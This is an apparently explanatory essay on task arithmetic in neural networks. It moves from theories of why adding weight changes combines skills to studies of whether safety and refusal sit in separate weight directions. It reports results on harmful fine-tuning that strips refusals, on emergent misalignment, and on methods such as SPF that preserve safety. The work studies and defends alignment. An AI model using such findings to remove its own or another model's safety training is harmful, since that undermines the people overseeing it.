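A neural network multiplies weights by values that depend on other weights, so adding two sets of weight changes is not guaranteed to combine their effects. The simplest explanation for why it often does is that fine-tuning changes the weights too little for interactions between the changes to matter. Tests on image classifiers show that this explanation is incomplete. Later explanations are based on which inputs a task vector affects, how training produced the vector, and how the tasks relate to each other.

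### The first-order account

Let f(x; θ) be one output of a network, such as its score for a particular next token, when the input is x and the weights are θ. The gradient ∇f(x; θ) is a list with one number for each weight, which shows how fast the output changes as that weight changes. For a small change τ, calculus gives the approximation

f(x; θ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ) + ∇f(x; θ) · τ

The dot means multiplying each weight's gradient by the change to that weight and adding up the results. For two small task vectors, the same approximation gives

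f(x; θ + τ₁ + τ₂) ≈ f(x; θ) + ∇f(x; θ) · τ₁ + ∇f(x; θ) · τ₂

The last two terms are the effects of τ₁ and τ₂ alone, so the effects add. Multiplying a vector by λ multiplies its effect by λ, so λ = −1 reverses the effect exactly, which would justify negation.

A network with two weights shows what the approximation leaves out. Suppose the network multiplies its input by both weights, f(x) = w₁w₂x, as a deep network does when one layer multiplies the output of another. With x = 1, changing w₁ by a and w₂ by b gives

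(w₁ + a)(w₂ + b) = w₁w₂ + aw₂ + bw₁ + ab

The first-order account keeps aw₂ and bw₁ but drops the cross term ab. In the table, the weights start at 2 and 3, so the output starts at 6. The vector τ₁ changes only w₁, and τ₂ changes only w₂.

| | Effect of τ₁ | Effect of τ₂ | Effect of both | Cross term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ₁ = (0.1, 0), τ₂ = (0, 0.2) | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.72 | 0.02 |
| τ₁ = (1, 0), τ₂ = (0, 2) | +3 | +4 | +9 | 2 |

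The cross term is interference, because it can't be predicted from the separate effects. When the weight changes are ten times larger, their separate effects are also ten times larger, but the cross term is a hundred times larger.

The cross term also makes subtracting vectors change the output by a different amount than adding them. Adding both of the larger vectors raised the output by 9, but subtracting them leaves weights of 1 and 1 and lowers it by only 5. The cross term stays positive when both vectors are negated because (−a)(−b) = ab.

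In a full-sized network, the cross term is roughly τ₁ · Hτ₂, where H is the Hessian, a matrix that shows how each weight's gradient changes when any weight changes. This term should be small because fine-tuning usually changes each weight very little, as Yu and colleagues found, and because in theory the approximation becomes exact as a network's layers become infinitely wide. But real layers have finite width, and small changes to billions of weights can have a large combined effect.

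Even if a model's output were perfectly linear in its weights, a vector for one task could still affect others. In the model f(x) = (w₁ + w₂)x, the effects of changing the two weights add exactly, but changing either weight alters the output for every nonzero input. A vector for reading traffic signs could therefore impair the recognition of handwritten digits even with no cross term between the two tasks' vectors.

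### Testing the linear explanation

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested whether the first-order account explains task arithmetic in CLIP, the image model that Ilharco and colleagues had used. They fine-tuned three sizes of CLIP on the same eight tasks, put the resulting task vectors into the first-order formula, and used the formula as a classifier. If the network had responded linearly to fine-tuning, this linearised model would have performed about as well as the fine-tuned one.

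The second and third rows of the table compare the two for the smallest model. The last row is for vectors from training the linearised model directly. The third column shows how much of the eight separate models' accuracy the merged model kept, and the last two columns show the effect of subtracting each vector in turn.

| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Accuracy, eight vectors added | Share of separate accuracy kept | Accuracy on unwanted task | Accuracy on ImageNet |
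|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 48.4% | – | 48.4% | 63.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4% | 76.5% | 24.0% | 60.7% |
| Same vectors, linearised model | 57.1% | 81.9% | 14.8% | 60.3% |
| Trained in linearised form | 76.5% | 85.4% | 10.9% | 60.8% |

When all eight vectors were added, linearising the smallest model cut its accuracy from 71.4% to 57.1%, and the two larger models lost about ten points each. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that ordinary task arithmetic also uses the nonlinear part of the network, so linearity can't fully explain why it works.

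The linearised model was still better at combining tasks. It kept a larger share of the accuracy its separate models had and forgot unwanted tasks more completely. It was worse at individual tasks, though. Dividing the second column by the third suggests that the separate models scored roughly 93% in ordinary form and 70% in linearised form. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning took CLIP outside the range where the first-order formula is accurate, but it also suggests that tasks interfere less with each other in a more linear model.

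### Weight disentanglement

To describe what task arithmetic does need, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues define weight disentanglement, the property that each task vector changes the model's outputs only on inputs of its own task. Let D₁, D₂ and so on be the sets of inputs that belong to each task, with no input in more than one set. A model with starting weights θ₀ is disentangled if, for the scaling coefficients in use,

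f(x; θ₀ + Σ λ_t τ_t) = f(x; θ₀ + λ_j τ_j) when x is in D_j

f(x; θ₀ + Σ λ_t τ_t) = f(x; θ₀) when x is in none of the sets

The first line means that a merged model gives the same output for a traffic sign as it would if only the traffic-sign vector had been added. The second means that it gives the same output for unrelated images as the original model.

They also write the property as a sum:

f(x; θ₀ + Σ λ_t τ_t) = g₀(x) + Σ g_t(x; λ_t τ_t)

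Each function g_t is zero outside D_t, and g₀ is zero inside every D_t. The g_t don't have to be linear in the weights. For example, doubling a vector could quadruple its effect on traffic signs, and the model would still be disentangled as long as outputs on other tasks didn't change. Disentanglement doesn't guarantee good performance, because a vector can affect only its own task and still make the model answer incorrectly there.

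For two tasks, they measure how far a model falls short with the disentanglement error:

ξ(λ₁, λ₂) = Σ E_{x in D_t} [ dist( f(x; θ₀ + λ_t τ_t), f(x; θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂) ) ], summed over t = 1, 2

Here E is the average over a task's inputs. For a classifier, the distance is 1 if the two models choose different labels and 0 if they agree. If adding the digit vector changes the label for 4% of traffic signs and adding the traffic-sign vector changes it for 6% of digits, the error is 0.10.

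The smallest CLIP model had a low error near its pre-trained weights and a higher error when both coefficients exceeded 1. This fits the results of Ilharco and colleagues, whose sums usually worked best with coefficients well below 1. The linearised version of the model kept a low error over a wider range of coefficients.

The measure covers only part of the definition. It samples inputs only from the two tasks, so a low error doesn't show that an edit leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged. It also misses any change in confidence that doesn't change the label.

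### What linearised training gained and lost

Linearised models combined tasks well but performed each one poorly, so Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained them in linearised form from the start. They used the first-order formula throughout training and optimised τ within it.

For the smallest model, this raised accuracy after adding eight vectors from 71.4% to 76.5%. After subtraction, accuracy on the unwanted tasks was 10.9% instead of 24.0%, with almost the same score on ImageNet. The gain from addition was smaller for the largest model, whose accuracy rose from 85.1% to 88.5%.

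Linearised training reduced single-task accuracy somewhat. By the same rough division as before, the separate models scored about 90% instead of 93% for the smallest CLIP, and about one point less for the largest. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which linearised training took two to three times as long and could double memory use. Crisostomi points out that the method can't improve existing task vectors, because it changes how a model is fine-tuned. That would rule it out for the many public models already fine-tuned in the usual way.

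Fine-tuning only the attention layers is simpler than linearised training and did better at addition. When Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on the smallest CLIP model, attention-only training gave a merged accuracy of 78.1%, compared with 74.7% for linearised training and 70.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. Linearised training remained better for negation, reducing accuracy on the unwanted tasks to 11.5%, compared with 19.4% for attention-only training.

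### What produces disentanglement

The definition of disentanglement describes success without explaining it, as Liu and colleagues also argue. One clue is that disentanglement seems to come from pre-training. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the addition experiment with networks trained from random weights. At the smallest model size, the separate models averaged 48.5% accuracy, but the merged model scored 5.5%, no better than guessing.

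That failure does not require cross terms, since linearised networks have none and also fell, from 27.8% to 3.8%. The effects of their vectors added exactly, so the vectors must have changed the outputs on one another's images. Larger cross terms could still contribute in networks that are not linearised, because training from scratch presumably moves the weights much further than fine-tuning does.

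The gradients show when this happens. Suppose a training step on an example x′ changes the weights in proportion to ∇f(x′). The output for another input x then changes in proportion to

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

This function is the neural tangent kernel. If it is close to zero for every pair of inputs from different tasks, training on one task has little effect on the other. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues split the kernel of a pre-trained CLIP model into component functions and looked at the ones the model used to classify satellite images. These were much stronger on satellite images than on pictures of cars, as disentanglement requires.

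Liu and colleagues propose that task-feature specialisation causes this separation. They treat each column of a weight matrix as belonging to one internal feature. A feature matters for a task if changing its activation changes the output on that task's inputs. They assume that no feature matters for more than one task.

In the first-order account, the vector τ_j leaves task t alone if

τ_j · ∇f(x; θ₀) = 0 for every x in D_t

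Suppose a network has two weights, and only the first affects its output on traffic signs. The gradient of that output might be (4, 0). If digits depend only on the second weight, the digit vector might be (0, 0.2). The dot product of the two is zero, so adding the digit vector leaves the traffic-sign output unchanged. If the second weight also matters a little for traffic signs, the gradient might be (4, 1), and adding the digit vector changes the output by 0.2. Tasks are thus disentangled if each depends on its own weights, but the proof relies on the linear approximation, which didn't fully describe ordinary fine-tuning.

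Specialisation would also make the columns for different tasks perpendicular. Liu and colleagues found that the angles between columns in a pre-trained CLIP model cluster sharply around 90 degrees. This is weak evidence of specialisation, because random vectors with hundreds of entries are also nearly perpendicular. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that complete specialisation is rare in practice, since different tasks can share features.

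Their remedy, OrthoReg, adds a penalty during fine-tuning. If ΔW is the change to a weight matrix, the penalty is

Σ ‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²

summed over the layers, where I is the identity matrix. It pushes the columns of each change towards being perpendicular to one another and of length 1. On the largest CLIP model, accuracy after adding eight vectors rose from 84.1% to 88.2%. The merged model also matched its separate models, keeping 100.1% of their accuracy compared with 89.2% before, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a near-total absence of interference.

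Part of that second improvement arises because the separate models are less accurate with the penalty. Dividing the merged models' scores by the share of accuracy they kept suggests that the separate models averaged about 94% without the penalty and 88% with it. For the smallest CLIP model, the estimates are 91% and 78%. OrthoReg produces better merged models but lowers single-task accuracy, so the share kept overstates the benefit.

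### A theory for language models, and a problem with its definition of negation

Sun and Raskutti (2026) extend the kernel approach to wide transformers in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*. They prove that the error in the first-order formula shrinks as the layers become wider. If the functions that the kernel can build from the two tasks' data are also orthogonal, weight disentanglement follows, up to the same error.

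This condition is sufficient but not necessary. When they added pairs of task vectors to GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, the merged models still worked well when the vectors were correlated. (How nearly perpendicular real task vectors are, and whether that separates safety from skills, is a question for measurement.)

In their proof, the pre-trained weights are very close to the random weights from which pre-training began, so pre-training hardly changes the kernel and could hardly create disentanglement either. This is difficult to reconcile with the CLIP experiments, in which networks could combine tasks only after pre-training.

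Their result on negation covers less than its name suggests. They define the negated model as

θ_neg = θ_ft − τ

Since τ = θ_ft − θ_pre, this is θ_pre, the starting model. The corollary therefore proves only that the model had a higher expected error on the task before fine-tuning than after. It doesn't cover the usual form of negation, θ_pre − λτ.

### Task vectors as gradients

A different explanation starts from how training produces a task vector. In *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025) consider full-batch gradient descent, where each step uses the whole training set. Let L_t be the loss on task t and η the learning rate. After one step,

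τ_t = −η∇L_t(θ₀)

so the task vector is exactly the negative gradient, multiplied by the learning rate. Adding the vectors for several tasks gives

θ₀ + λ Σ τ_t = θ₀ − λη Σ ∇L_t(θ₀)

The right-hand side is one step of joint training on all the tasks, with learning rate λη. This result is exact and doesn't need a linear network. It explains why addition can work, since addition after one step is the same as joint training.

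From the second step onwards, the two procedures differ. In joint training, each task's gradient is measured at weights that the other tasks have already changed, while separate runs ignore those changes. Let g_t be the gradient for task t at θ₀, G the sum of these gradients, and H_t the Hessian of the loss. After two steps, the difference is

θ_added − θ_joint = λη² Σ H_t(g_t − λG) + terms of order η³

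(Zhou and colleagues print the η² term with the opposite sign and without the leading λ, which doesn't affect its order.) Halving the learning rate shrinks this gap to about a quarter of its size for the same number of steps.

For example, the gap grows in a model with one weight. Suppose the weight θ starts at 0, the two losses are ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ − 2)², and the learning rate is 0.1.

| | Task 1 alone | Task 2 alone | Vectors added, λ = 1 | Joint training |
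|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Two steps | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Fully trained | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |

After full training, the sum overshoots the best joint answer by a factor of two, because both tasks moved the same weight in the same direction. Setting λ to 0.5 corrects this. Such overlap may be one reason sums of real task vectors often need coefficients below 1.

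In experiments on seven image tasks, merging models after one epoch (one pass through the training data) worked about as well as merging fully trained ones. The first epoch also accounted for the largest share of the total gradient length. Zhou and colleagues report that the gradients from the first five epochs had cosine similarities above 0.8 with the first epoch's gradient. Crisostomi, a co-author, compares the total change in the weights so far with the change from the first epoch. That similarity was above 0.8 after two epochs and still above 0.6 after ten, so the direction drifted but didn't reverse.

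This agrees with earlier experiments by the same group, in which merging more often, after shorter periods of training, produced better merged models for the same total amount of fine-tuning.

The theorem doesn't cover ordinary training, in which an epoch contains many steps on small batches and an optimiser such as Adam adjusts the step sizes. Crisostomi describes extending it to these methods as an open problem. The explicit limit on the η² term also applies only to simple feed-forward networks, not transformers.

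The same algebra helps to explain negation. If fine-tuning consists of one full-batch gradient step, subtracting the resulting task vector gives θ₀ + λη∇L(θ₀), which is one step of gradient ascent. Repeated ascent, which destroyed GPT-2, probably does more damage because it recalculates the gradient at each step and can keep raising the loss without limit. Subtraction moves the weights only once, by a distance the researchers choose.

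### How the relation between tasks matters

Joint training can still fail if the tasks conflict. In *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove when addition and negation succeed in a small transformer, without assuming that the model is linear.

The model has one attention layer with a single head, followed by a small feed-forward network, and it answers yes or no. Each task has a pattern μ. Every token in an input is μ, its opposite −μ, or one of several irrelevant patterns. The answer is yes if μ occurs more often than −μ, and no if less often. The correlation between two tasks is the dot product of their patterns, ρ = μ₁ · μ₂. The tasks are aligned if ρ is positive, irrelevant if it is zero, and contradictory if it is negative.

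Li and colleagues add the first task vector at full strength and the second with coefficient λ:

θ = θ₀ + τ₁ + λτ₂

The merged model provably has low error on both tasks if ρ ≥ 0 and λ is at least about 1 − ρ but not too large. If the tasks contradict each other, no λ works for both.

A much simpler model shows where these conditions come from. Suppose the merged model recognises patterns by their dot product with μ₁ + λμ₂. Since each pattern has length 1, its scores are

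score on task 1 = 1 + λρ

score on task 2 = ρ + λ

The training target is a score of at least 1. With ρ = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, the first task scores 1.25 and the second scores 1, so both reach the target with the second vector at half strength. With ρ = −0.5, the second task needs λ = 1.5 to reach the target, which reduces the first task's score to 0.25.

Negation aims to worsen performance on task 2 while preserving it on task 1. If the tasks are irrelevant, λ can be zero or negative, as long as it isn't too negative. If they are contradictory, a moderately negative λ works, though the paper prints the upper end of this range in three different ways. For aligned tasks, the theorem gives only a small λ of zero or above, and only when the alignment is weak. In the simpler model, setting λ = −0.5 with ρ = 0.5 reduces the score on task 2 to 0 but also reduces the score on task 1 to 0.75.

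Li and colleagues tested these predictions on a vision transformer that classified handwritten digits as odd or even. They coloured the digits red or green so that colour was a helpful clue in both datasets, in only one, or in both but with opposite meanings. Each cell gives accuracy on task 1 and then task 2, at the best λ they found.

| | Keeping both tasks | Removing task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 91.8% / 88.4% (λ = 1.4) | 95.0% / 50.3% (λ = −0.6) |
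| Aligned | 95.6% / 92.5% (λ = 0.2) | 95.2% / 90.5% (λ = 0) |
| Contradictory | 79.5% / 62.5% (λ = 0.6) | 94.2% / 5.0% (λ = −1) |

The results follow the theorem, but in the last one the model still has the information and gives the opposite answer, rather than forgetting the task in the usual sense. It gets only 5% of the answers right, while a model that had forgotten the task would get about half right by guessing.

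The theorem also uses a weak notion of removal. Its starting weights are random, so the model can't do task 2 before it receives the vector for that task. Leaving the vector out (λ = 0) therefore counts as successful removal for irrelevant tasks. The theorem doesn't cover removing a behaviour that comes from pre-training, such as GPT-2's toxicity.

Li and colleagues also show that a suitable weighted sum of old task vectors can solve a new task whose pattern overlaps with at least one old pattern. In the digit experiment, coefficients of 1.2 and −0.6 gave 91.7% accuracy on a new colour arrangement, close to the 92.2% from fine-tuning on it directly. They also prove that these results still hold after removing the smallest rows of a task vector or replacing its matrices with rank-1 matrices. This somewhat supports trimming methods such as TIES, though rank 1 is enough only because each task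 in their model has a single pattern.

### Why refusal is a harder case

None of these accounts was developed or tested on refusal. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, where it is clear which pictures belong to which task. The accounts' predictions for a broad trait have to be inferred.

The definition of weight disentanglement is the hardest to apply, because it assumes that tasks have separate inputs. A harmful medical question, for example, belongs both to medicine and to the requests that a model should refuse. Applying the first line of the definition to both tasks would require the merged model's output to equal both the medical specialist's and the aligned model's. If the specialist answers and the aligned model refuses, no merged model can match both.

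Assigning every harmful request to refusal and only harmless questions to medicine would avoid the overlap. Disentanglement would then match what a developer wants, which is for the medical vector to leave refusals unchanged and the safety vector to leave ordinary medical answers unchanged. But this boundary depends on what the user asks for and how the answer could be used, not on the topic. Results showing that CLIP separates satellite images from cars are therefore weak evidence that a language model's weights separate two medical questions that differ mainly in intent.

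Traits such as agreeableness or a polite tone are harder still, because they affect almost every answer. Their inputs therefore overlap with those of every other task. A vector for such a trait should change how the model answers without changing the content, and disentanglement by input doesn't measure whether it does.

The first-order account doesn't need separate inputs. Let s(x) be a score for a model's tendency to refuse the prompt x. Adding a safety vector δ with coefficient γ changes this score by about γ∇s(x) · δ, which varies with the prompt. Suppose fine-tuning lowered the score by 3 for both a direct request and a disguised one, and the safety vector at full strength raises it by 6 for the direct request and 2 for the disguised one. Restoring the original scores takes γ = 0.5 for the direct request and γ = 1.5 for the disguised one. At γ = 1.5, the direct request's score ends up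 6 above its original value, and harmless prompts with a similar gradient may be refused too, even if all the effects add perfectly.

In the gradient account, adding a safety vector to a specialist model, such as a medical one, approximates training one model on both datasets. The merged model should refuse harmful medical questions if joint training would teach it to, and if neither fine-tuning run moved the weights too far from their starting point. Large developers' alignment vectors come from long training, often with reinforcement learning, so the one-step result describes them poorly. MergeAlign nevertheless succeeded with such a vector on Llama-3, so long training doesn't always prevent addition from working.

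The theorem by Li and colleagues suggests that refusal should combine well with an irrelevant skill when both vectors have coefficients of about 1, as Thakkar and colleagues found for medicine and finance, and that no coefficient can combine refusal with a vector for answering harmful requests. But the theorem uses a single correlation for each pair of tasks, while refusal and helpfulness may support each other on prompts where a good answer explains a danger and conflict on prompts where the most helpful answer is harmful.

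Shared features pose a similar problem for Liu and colleagues' explanation. A model has to understand a request to refuse it, and a model specialised in medicine needs many of the same features to answer it. If fine-tuning changes those features, the guarantee of disentanglement no longer applies. Addition can still work, because specialisation is sufficient but not necessary for disentanglement, and changing a shared feature can have little effect on refusal.

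Researchers could test these predictions by adapting the disentanglement error to track whether the model refuses instead of which image label it predicts. They would measure how often adding a medical vector changes whether the model refuses harmful medical questions, harmless medical questions and harmful questions from other fields. Separately, they could add the safety vector to the medical specialist and count how many harmless questions the specialist starts to refuse.

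## Measurements of whether safety has its own directions in the weights

Developers could add or remove safety without side effects if safety training changed the weights in directions that no other skill used. The earliest relevant measurement concerns image tasks. Ilharco and colleagues compared the task vectors of the eight CLIP classifiers using cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

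Perpendicular vectors have a cosine similarity of 0, and opposite vectors have one of −1. The two vectors in the TIES example, (+0.06, −0.04, +0.01) and (−0.03, +0.01, +0.05), have a cosine similarity of about −0.39.

Vectors for different tasks were usually close to perpendicular. The most similar vectors came from related tasks, such as the two that used satellite images or the three that involved reading digits (handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs). Ilharco and colleagues speculated that adding vectors causes little interference because they are nearly perpendicular, but didn't test this explanation.

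Nearly perpendicular vectors are weak evidence of separate tasks, as with the columns that Liu and colleagues measured, because random vectors are also nearly perpendicular. Two random vectors with d entries typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√d in magnitude, which is 0.0001 for a hundred million weights. Addition can also work when vectors aren't perpendicular, since Sun and Raskutti successfully merged correlated vectors in GPT-Neo.

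Cosine similarity can also miss shared structure. Suppose one task's change to a weight matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another's has the rows (1, 0) and (0, −1). Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the changes are perpendicular, yet both alter the same two outputs. A safety vector could likewise be perpendicular to a maths vector and still act on the same parts of the network. Researchers looking for a safety subspace therefore need to compare sets of directions.

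### Building a candidate safety subspace

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether safety has its own directions in the weights of five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They computed an alignment update by subtracting the base model's weights from those of the developer's aligned model. Because alignment also teaches a model to follow instructions, they computed a second update by fine-tuning base models only on the safe answers in BeaverTails and subtracting the base weights.

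Singular value decomposition writes the update to each weight matrix as a sum:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term responds to one input pattern v and changes the output in one direction u, with strength σ. The vectors u and v are called singular vectors, and the terms are ordered from strongest to weakest. The candidate safety subspace consists of the first k output directions. As in LSSF, the projection is P_k = U_kU_kᵀ, where the columns of U_k are these k directions. Ponkshe and colleagues varied k from 1% to 99% of the available directions.

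They then fine-tuned the aligned models on 20,000 maths problems or on 4,000 harmful questions with harmful answers. The projection splits the resulting change Δ into a part inside the subspace, P_kΔ, and a part outside it, Δ − P_kΔ. For example, if Δ has the rows (0.2, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.2), and the subspace contains only the first output, the projection keeps the first row and sets the second to zero. The squared entries sum to 0.05 in the first row and 0.25 in the whole matrix, so 20% of the squared length of Δ lies inside the subspace.

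The subspace did not contain a larger share of the harmful change than of the maths change, which suggests that it isn't specific to safety. For both kinds of training, the share grew in proportion to k, as it did for random subspaces.

### Effects on useful and harmful training

The size of a change doesn't determine its effect on behaviour, so Ponkshe and colleagues also tested the aligned model with only P_kΔ added. They measured accuracy on GSM8K for maths training and, for harmful training, had GPT-4o mini rate the model's answers to AdvBench requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

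The experiments used two random controls. "Random-K" picks k singular vectors at random from the same alignment update, which tests whether the strongest ones are special. "Random" takes the strongest singular vectors of a random matrix, which tests whether the alignment update matters at all. Each method kept about the same share of the fine-tuning change, so differences between the methods come from the direction of the part they kept.

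The table gives the results when each method kept half of the directions. Cells for the random halves list Random-K and then Random.

| | Maths accuracy, before → after full change | Top half | Random halves | Harm score, before → after full change | Top half | Random halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13% → 36% | 25% | 23% / 22% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.37 / 3.34 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47% → 61% | 55% | 53% / 53% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.78 / 1.74 |
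| Qwen2.5-3B | 61% → 72% | 65% | 64% / 64% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.62 / 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 81% | 76% | 74% / 75% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.53 / 1.48 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20% → 30% | 26% | 25% / 25% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.09 / 2.15 |

In every model, the top half gave higher maths accuracy and more harmful answers than either random half. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that weight changes along these directions have large effects in general, and that the directions don't encode safety in particular.

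The scores only partly support this, because the top directions seem to matter more for harmful training than for maths. In Llama-2-7B, the top half reproduced 52% of the rise in the harm score, compared with 21% and 25% for the random halves. For maths, it reproduced 60% of the gain, compared with 50% for both random halves. Qwen2.5-3B shows a similar pattern. The comparison is rough because the maths gains are small and rounded to whole percentage points, but the directions may still be partly specific to safety.

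The second candidate subspace has a different weakness, which is that it comes from an update that made the model only slightly safer and so may contain little of what makes a well-aligned model safe. Ponkshe and colleagues' own safety tuning lowered Llama-2-7B's harm score only from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's aligned version scored 1.74.

Other checks supported the main result. General knowledge stayed stable in the two models tested, at 61–62% and 64–65% on MMLU, so the projections hadn't simply damaged the models. The models also refused only 3% to 6% of the harmless questions in XSTest, a test of over-refusal. Projecting one layer at a time in Qwen2.5-1.5B didn't separate safety from maths at any layer, and using DPO for the safety tuning of Llama-3.2-1B gave the same pattern.

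### Removing directions from a mixed update

A company that fine-tunes models for customers is more likely to face a dataset that is mostly harmless. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore trained the models on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful examples, and removed the part of the change inside the candidate subspace:

θ_new = θ_aligned + (I − P_k)Δ

Harmful answers and maths accuracy fell together as k increased. If the subspace separated safety from other learning, harmful answers should have fallen much more than maths accuracy. Removing the top alignment directions reduced maths accuracy more than removing random ones did, while harmful answers fell at a similar rate, so random removal worked better for this dataset.

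The scores in their tables are for the reverse operation, which keeps only the part inside the subspace. In Qwen2.5-3B, training on the mixture raised maths accuracy from 61% to 73% and the harm score from 1.47 to 1.99. Keeping only the top half of the directions gave 65% accuracy and a harm score of 1.69, while the random halves gave 64% accuracy and harm scores of 1.62 and 1.57. Here too, the top directions carried somewhat more of both the accuracy gain and the increase in harm.

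### Overlap between updates

A safety subspace might still exist outside the top directions of the alignment update. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of the updates with each other. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are the k₁ and k₂ strongest output directions of two updates, their overlap is

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

where the numerator is the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if one set of directions lies entirely within the other and 0 if the two are perpendicular. For two planes that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular, it is 0.5. Random subspaces in d dimensions have an expected overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d, which serves as the baseline.

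If alignment makes a model safer and harmful training makes it less safe by acting through a shared safety subspace, their weight updates should overlap strongly. All pairs of updates overlapped more than random subspaces would, but the alignment and harmful updates were not the closest pair in any model or layer. The maths and harmful updates overlapped most, except in the models that Ponkshe and colleagues had safety-tuned themselves, where the maths and safety updates were closest.

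The result for the developers' aligned models may have a simpler explanation, which is that the maths and harmful updates resemble each other because of how they were trained, whatever the data taught. Ponkshe and colleagues produced both updates with the same training settings, starting from the same aligned model. The alignment update started from the base model and came from the developer's much longer training. This explanation can't fully account for the result for the safety-tuned models, where the maths and harmful updates again shared a starting point but weren't the closest pair.

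Ponkshe and colleagues found a similar lack of separation in the activations. They passed 5,000 maths prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through the models and compared the strongest directions in the activations. The directions from the two harmful sets didn't always overlap more with each other than with those from the maths prompts.

Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a direction in the activations can strongly affect refusal in one particular model, so their findings are compatible with methods that control refusal this way, such as SPECTRA. They dispute the stronger claim that a small, stable set of directions carries safety and nothing else, even after further fine-tuning.

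### Blocking a persona subspace in the weights

To test a related idea for emergent misalignment, Nadaf had an unmodified Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as careful. The differences in the model's activations between the two readings gave a small "persona" subspace, which was largely shared across medicine, finance, sports and code.

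Removing this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on harmful advice reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. In a separate experiment, Nadaf instead blocked weight changes along the persona subspace by removing that part of the gradient at each training step. The model gave misaligned answers 26.6% of the time, compared with 26.7% without the block.

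Nadaf cautions that the two experiments trained different parts of the network. The activation experiment trained seven types of weight matrix, while the weight experiment trained only the two types that add their output to the model's main stream of activations. Each result can therefore be compared with its own control, but the two results don't provide a direct comparison between editing activations and editing weights.

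The structure of the network suggests one reason for the failure. If P is the projection onto the persona subspace, the block ensures that PΔW = 0, so for a fixed input x,

P(W + ΔW)x = PWx

For the same input, the matrix writes exactly as much along the persona directions as before. But training also changes earlier layers, so the matrix receives a different input, x′. Its output along the persona directions is then PWx′, which can be much larger even though no weight has changed in those directions. Similarly, in the SPECTRA work, most of the refusal signal lost at one layer was due to changes in earlier layers.

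In a third version, Nadaf allowed weight changes only along the persona subspace. Broad misalignment reached 11.5%, and the share of answers showing the trained behaviour fell from 90.2% to 50.7%. Changes within the subspace can therefore produce some broad misalignment, but the model can also become misaligned without them.

He also tried removing the persona part from the weight changes of finished misaligned models. That part made up only 0.3% of the total change, and removing it didn't selectively reduce misalignment in any of the three models tested.

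Directions taken from the weights worked slightly better. Nadaf built another subspace from the weight changes of the misaligned models and blocked it during training. This reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers by 0.54 nats, compared with 0.15 for a random subspace, although the effect was only borderline significant (p = 0.052) when each prompt was counted once. Blocking the subspace also greatly weakened the model's ability to write a convincing bad character on request, with the corresponding preference falling from 9.31 to 3.50 nats. Blocking the random subspace left this ability intact, so the weight-derived directions seem to be involved in both misalignment and a legitimate skill.

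### Evidence for a small set of safety directions

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, do find that safety is concentrated in a few directions. They examined gradients instead of completed updates, and measured how much of each gradient's squared length lay in its ten strongest directions.

| Share in top ten directions | Safety | Maths | Code |
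|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85% | 45% | 35% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 88% | 48% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 90% | 32% | 40% |

Safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF) compares the task's gradient with the gradient from one example of a refusal. When the two conflict, it removes the strongest safety directions from the task's gradient before changing the weights.

SPF largely prevented fine-tuning from making the model less safe. Training Llama on 100 harmful examples raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 1.5% to 95.5%, but only to 1.9% with SPF. After maths training, the model answered 7.6% of harmful requests without SPF and none with it, while maths accuracy was almost the same (84.9% and 84.7%).

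The low rank of the safety gradient may come partly from the training examples. A weight matrix's gradient is a sum with one term per token, so a 20-token example can produce at most 20 independent directions. Refusals are also short and similar, while solutions to maths problems vary more. Any dataset that teaches a model to give almost the same short answer every time might produce an equally concentrated gradient. A set of harmless questions that all require one fixed reply would be a good control.

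Safety can be concentrated in a few directions that other tasks also use. Zhang and colleagues found that safety gradients often conflict with those for maths and code, and SPF would have nothing to remove if those tasks didn't use the safety directions. Their proof that SPF preserves learning assumes that the safety directions are random relative to the task's gradient, which is hard to reconcile with the conflict they measured. Their experiments are better evidence that SPF interferes little with learning.

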